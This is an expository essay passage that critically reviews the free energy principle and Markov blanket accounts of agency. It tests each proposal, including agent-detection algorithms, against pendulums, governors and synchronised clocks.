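A damped pendulum in still air is a degenerate case, since it is certain to end up in a single state. Outdoors, gusts can keep it moving. Suppose that random gusts and friction balance, so that the standard pendulum's angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The surprise of each state is then proportional to its energy above rest, plus a constant, so the pendulum's surprise falls exactly when it loses energy. For example, the pendulum is about 90 times as likely to be motionless at the vertical as motionless at 6 degrees.

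*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) mathematically divides the motion of such a system into two parts. One part moves toward more probable states, countering the spread caused by noise. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states. In the pendulum, friction produces the first part, and the second is the swing it would have without friction.

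The argument that the system is inferring its surroundings then goes as follows.

1. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely state of the inside and a most likely state of the outside.
2. If these match up one to one, an observer can work out the most likely outside from the most likely inside, and can therefore treat the inside as holding a guess about the outside.
3. Free energy measures how good the guess is. It equals the surprise of the blanket's state plus the mismatch between the guessed probabilities for the outside and the correct ones. The mismatch is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.
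4. Under further conditions on how the parts affect one another, the system's average motion reduces free energy. The inside then appears to be improving its guess, and the active states appear to be keeping the senses in their expected range.

This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the system's "expectations" are just the probabilities of its steady state. Anything that keeps returning to its usual states, including the pendulum in the wind, "expects" them in this sense.

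The steady state is also a strange assumption for living things. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) connects survival with ergodicity, meaning that the proportion of time an organism spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there. But a frog spends weeks as a tadpole, and once it is an adult, the probability of finding it in that state is zero. A defender can limit the claim to a period in which the frog changes little, but then has to choose the period.

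### Two pendulums on a beam

Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that every system with a Markov blanket performs some kind of active inference, the principle's term for perceiving and acting so as to reduce free energy. Their example is two pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly, the beam pushes the other pendulum, and the two eventually synchronise. The pendulums do not synchronise if someone holds the beam still. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as the blanket. Once the clocks have synchronised, an observer can work out the state of one pendulum from the other, so each counts as inferring the other. They call this "mere active inference".

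Autonomous systems do more, which Kirchhoff and colleagues call adaptive active inference. Such a system chooses between actions by inferring what would follow from each. For example, an animal that can't swim avoids a riverbank without having to fall in first. A clock pendulum cannot change its relation to its surroundings in this way. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that could jump between beams, and suggest that these pendulums would look for beams whose tiny movements revealed other pendulums.

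This classifies the pendulum correctly, but the blanket and the steady state contribute nothing to that result. The distinction depends on whether a system has a model of the consequences of its possible actions, similar to the anticipation *A Matter of Time* requires. It also needs a stricter sense of "model". If synchrony is enough for one clock to be a model of another, an observer could say that a pendulum's present state is a model of its own future. Kirchhoff and colleagues can reply that the pendulum doesn't select among futures, but that requires an account of which options a system really has, which MEG also lacked.

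They add that the ultimate aim of adaptive inference is to become like one of Huygens' pendulums, in a world so predictable that there is no uncertainty about what to do. On this view, a pendulum resembles an agent with nothing left to do. Their example is the sea squirt, which eats its own brain once it has attached itself to a suitable spot.

The beam also fails as a Markov blanket because the pendulums are not statistically independent given its state, even though it carries all the influence between them. Suppose the clocks are identical and settle into swinging in exactly opposite directions, as Huygens' clocks did. Their pushes cancel and the beam stays still, so its state doesn't show where either pendulum is in its swing. If an observer samples them at 16 moments in each full swing, each pendulum's state has 4 bits of entropy, and learning the state of one removes all 4 bits of uncertainty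 about the other. If the beam were a Markov blanket, learning one pendulum's state would remove no uncertainty about the other once the beam's state was known. The two pendulums jointly cause the beam's motion, so someone who knows that motion and one pendulum's push can work out the other's. The power surge belonged in the movement's blanket for the same reason, since movement and surges can both set off the alarm.

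### A generative model for a governor

A generative model describes how hidden causes produce what a system senses. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) constructs one for the Watt governor. In the model, the governor "observes" the angle of its arms, which equals a hidden state plus noise. The hidden state returns to a target angle at a rate α.

With bell-shaped noise, free energy is a weighted sum of two squared errors (plus a constant). One is the difference between the observed angle and the estimated one. The other is the difference between how the estimate changes and how the model predicts it should change. Baltieri and colleagues then make α very large, so the estimate jumps straight to the target and only the action is left to adjust. After they choose the remaining constants to match the engine, reducing free energy gives

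rate of change of engine speed = −constant × (arm angle − target angle).

Ordinary mechanics gives the same equation for small departures from the steady speed.

Baltieri and colleagues think it is a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the choice of α come from whoever is describing it. They therefore do not conclude that governors make predictions, and they compare the mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the right force. Their caution is justified. They chose the constants to reproduce a known equation, so the match is not evidence that the governor performs inference, just as the test world of McGregor and colleagues was not evidence that a pendulum has a goal.

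The boundary is just as flexible. In a footnote, Baltieri and colleagues observe that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls. They suggest that the asymmetry condition of Barandiaran and colleagues might determine which one is the agent, but leave this for later work. They still value active inference as a common mathematical language for control theory, cybernetics and neuroscience.

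### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that such a boundary exists.

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick when a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or when the patient decides to kick. If the patient's motor command counts as internal, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, like the power surge, so it belongs to the blanket and is part of the patient's boundary. A more detailed model could put the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons, which would move the blanket. But a still more detailed model is always possible, and the choice of model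 depends partly on the data and the purpose.

Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar criticism of an influential 2013 simulation, which Friston used to show blankets forming by themselves in a "primordial soup". Particles move through a fluid under short-range forces, and a third of them can't affect the others electrochemically. Friston connected particles that affected each other electrochemically at the end of the run, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and identified their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded these eight like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the forces have such a short range. They also ask why the analysis ignored mechanical forces, and say it is unclear whether the soup had reached a steady state when the simulation stopped.

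*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* appeared with 35 commentaries. In one of them, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome the distinction between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real, but think the two lie on a continuum. Others are content to treat them as tools. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* lists synchronised pendulums as a natural phenomenon and active inference as something scientists construct to describe it.

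A continuum seems right, because some models do more than summarise data. The model of the two clocks correctly predicts that they will not synchronise if the beam is held still, so the beam's role is a fact about the clocks. But we learn this by intervening on the beam, and a Markov blanket calculated from a record of the clocks would not have revealed it.

### How many systems meet the conditions

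Aguilera and colleagues test the principle on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, linear ones with random noise and weak connections between their parts. They first assume that the inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states. This does not guarantee a Markov blanket, because correlations build up as influences travel round the loop. For weak connections, the leftover dependence between inside and outside is roughly proportional to

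(effect of senses on outside × effect of senses on inside) + (effect of actions on outside × effect of actions on inside).

The leftover correlation is zero only for particular combinations of values, but it can be small. If each effect has a strength of 0.1, on a scale where each variable's own tendency to return to its average is 1, the correlation is about 0.005. Aguilera and colleagues accept that very weakly connected systems have approximate blankets.

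The condition on solenoidal flow is harder to meet. The derivation connects average motion with free energy only if this flow does not link the outside, the senses, the active states and the inside with one another. In these systems, that requires any two parts to affect each other exactly equally. Since the outside does not act directly on the active states, the active states could not act directly on the outside either. Actions would have to reach the world through the senses, and sensations would have to reach the inside through the active states, which fits a row of weights joined by springs in thick oil better than it fits an animal.

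Aguilera and colleagues also object to inferring what a system does from its average motion. When the pendulum in the gusts is at 2 degrees, for example, it is as likely to be moving outwards as inwards, so its average velocity there is zero. But its typical speed is about 6 degrees a second, and its direction depends on where it has just been, which the average leaves out. In the linear systems they studied, the average motion given the blanket's state was also a poor guide to how the most likely outside state changed.

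One defence of the principle is that it describes behaviour only on average, much as neuroscientists average a brain's responses to a repeated stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms maximise their fitness on average, which tells us little about what any one organism will do.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr answer an earlier technical critique by saying that the principle applies only to blankets that arise because some parts of a system don't directly affect others. They acknowledge that early versions did not make this explicit, and argue that the proposed counterexamples refute one particular equation rather than the principle's assumptions. In reply to Aguilera and colleagues, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) denies that the absence of solenoidal links is a strict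 sign of being a system, and says the reading they criticise is not completely faithful to the principle.

If the defenders are right, the principle applies more widely than Aguilera and colleagues found, but this doesn't help it identify agents. The strict conditions exclude most animals, and looser ones let pendulums and governors back in. In either case, something like Kirchhoff and colleagues' adaptive inference is still needed to separate agents from other systems.

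### Keeping track of something that moves

Even a correct boundary may be correct for only a moment. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, imagine an exact model of the whole biosphere and ask how one would find a bacterium in it. They identify three difficulties:

- **Metabolism.** If the model tracks particles, the bacterium's particles will later be scattered around its environment, and it will consist of others.
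- **Motility.** If the model instead records what is happening at each point in space, the bacterium will move to other points.
- **Counterfactual variation.** The bacterium might turn left in one possible history and right in another, so different variables belong to it in each.

A pendulum avoids the first difficulty because it keeps its atoms, but it still faces the second. In a video, the bob occupies different pixels as it swings, and describing it by its angle assumes that the tracking problem has already been solved. Motion alone therefore doesn't separate agents from pendulums, although a fixed list of particles would keep identifying a pendulum but not a bacterium, whose atoms are replaced over time.

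Recalculating a blanket at every moment, as Friston's soup method allows, deals with changing particles. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that it leaves identity unsettled. If two similar structures collide and one emerges, nothing in the separate snapshots determines which of the two it is. Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend through both space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. To score a pattern, he divides it into parts and calculates

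log [probability of the whole pattern / product of the probabilities of its parts],

then takes the lowest value over all possible divisions.

A frictionless pendulum passes easily. If an observer samples it 16 times per full swing and every starting point is equally likely, any stretch of its path has a probability of 1/16, and so does each part of that stretch. The score is therefore at least log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A pendulum that is certain to hang at rest scores zero, because each part of its path is already certain and the other parts can't make it more probable. Biehl does not present the score as a test for agency, and notes that soap bubbles have the property it measures too. He also requires an agent to act, perceive and pursue goals, but he leaves goals undefined.

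*Causal blankets* (2020) removes the assumption of a steady state. It starts with a system that someone has already divided into two parts, an inside and an outside. The sensory variable groups the outside's possible histories by their effect on what the inside does next. The active variable groups the inside's possible histories by their effect on what the outside does next. Every system divided this way has exactly one such blanket, apart from relabelling, even if its probabilities keep changing.

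Causal blankets also allow for memory, because they concern what each part contributes to the other's future. Someone sitting still with their eyes closed who remembers where their keys are has information about the outside that is absent from their present sensations and actions. An ordinary Markov blanket forbids this, so it excludes a feature that many agents have.

But a pendulum and a person who pushes it also have a causal blanket. The force of the push is the pendulum's sensory variable, and whatever the person responds to in its swing is its active variable. *Causal blankets* proposes a measure of how well such a loop describes a system, based on whether the next states of the two parts are independent given their past. The pendulum's past, including the push, determines its next state, so the description is perfect by this measure. Dropping the steady-state assumption also makes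 the probabilities harder to learn in practice. If they keep changing, the observer has to learn them from many repetitions of the same process, which a single animal's life doesn't provide.

### Finding agents in unlabelled data

These methods need someone to decide what counts as the system, or at least to supply a model of the whole. A more ambitious approach gives an algorithm a table of unlabelled measurements and lets it find the boundaries.

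Dynamic Markov blanket detection, from 2025, does this for objects in general. It labels each small element as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it, and lets the labels change over time. It also learns rules for how each type of object behaves. It can therefore follow a flame along a stationary fuse. In simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of a simple cell and of Newton's cradle, a desk toy with a row of hanging balls. Each ball is a pendulum, so the method should easily find a pendulum. This is consistent with its aim, which is to find objects rather than to distinguish agents among them. A learning agent would be harder to describe, since its rule of behaviour changes as well as its boundary.

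Unsupervised agent discovery, a method proposed by Gunnar Zarncke, does aim to find agents. Its algorithm has five steps.

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into a chosen number of clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small amount of leftover information because real boundaries leak.
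4. If the test fails, reduce the number of clusters and try again.
5. Label each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything else as external.

Zarncke tested this approach on simulated agents with simple controllers in a shared environment. Agents that interacted or shared resources soon counted as one agent, because they were no longer independent. Separate agents that did exactly the same thing also counted as one, so solar panels in different places that all respond identically to the sun would be a single agent. Variables that rarely changed were often misclassified, so even simple agents needed long recordings. Long recordings are a problem when agents learn, because they may mix an agent's old policy with its new one.

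The algorithm would discard a pendulum at rest in the first step, but it would report a frictionless pendulum in motion as an agent. With 16 readings per full swing, the angle and angular velocity share 2 bits of information, so they form a cluster when the other variables are unrelated. They also pass the blanket test perfectly because together they determine the pendulum's next state, so nothing outside can add information about it. Zarncke suggests inferring each agent's goals from its inputs and outputs as a later step, but this would not remove the pendulum either, since some goal always fits.

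Two identical pendulums swinging in step in different buildings would do worse, like the solar panels. Their angles share 3 bits, more than the 2 bits that each pendulum's angle shares with its own velocity. An algorithm looking for two clusters would therefore group the angles together and the velocities together. These clusters fail the blanket test, because knowing only an angle leaves 1 bit of shared uncertainty about what both clusters will do next. The algorithm would then try a single cluster and report one agent spread across two buildings. Stopping one pendulum would reveal the mistake, because the other would keep swinging, but the algorithm can't run this experiment with only a recording.
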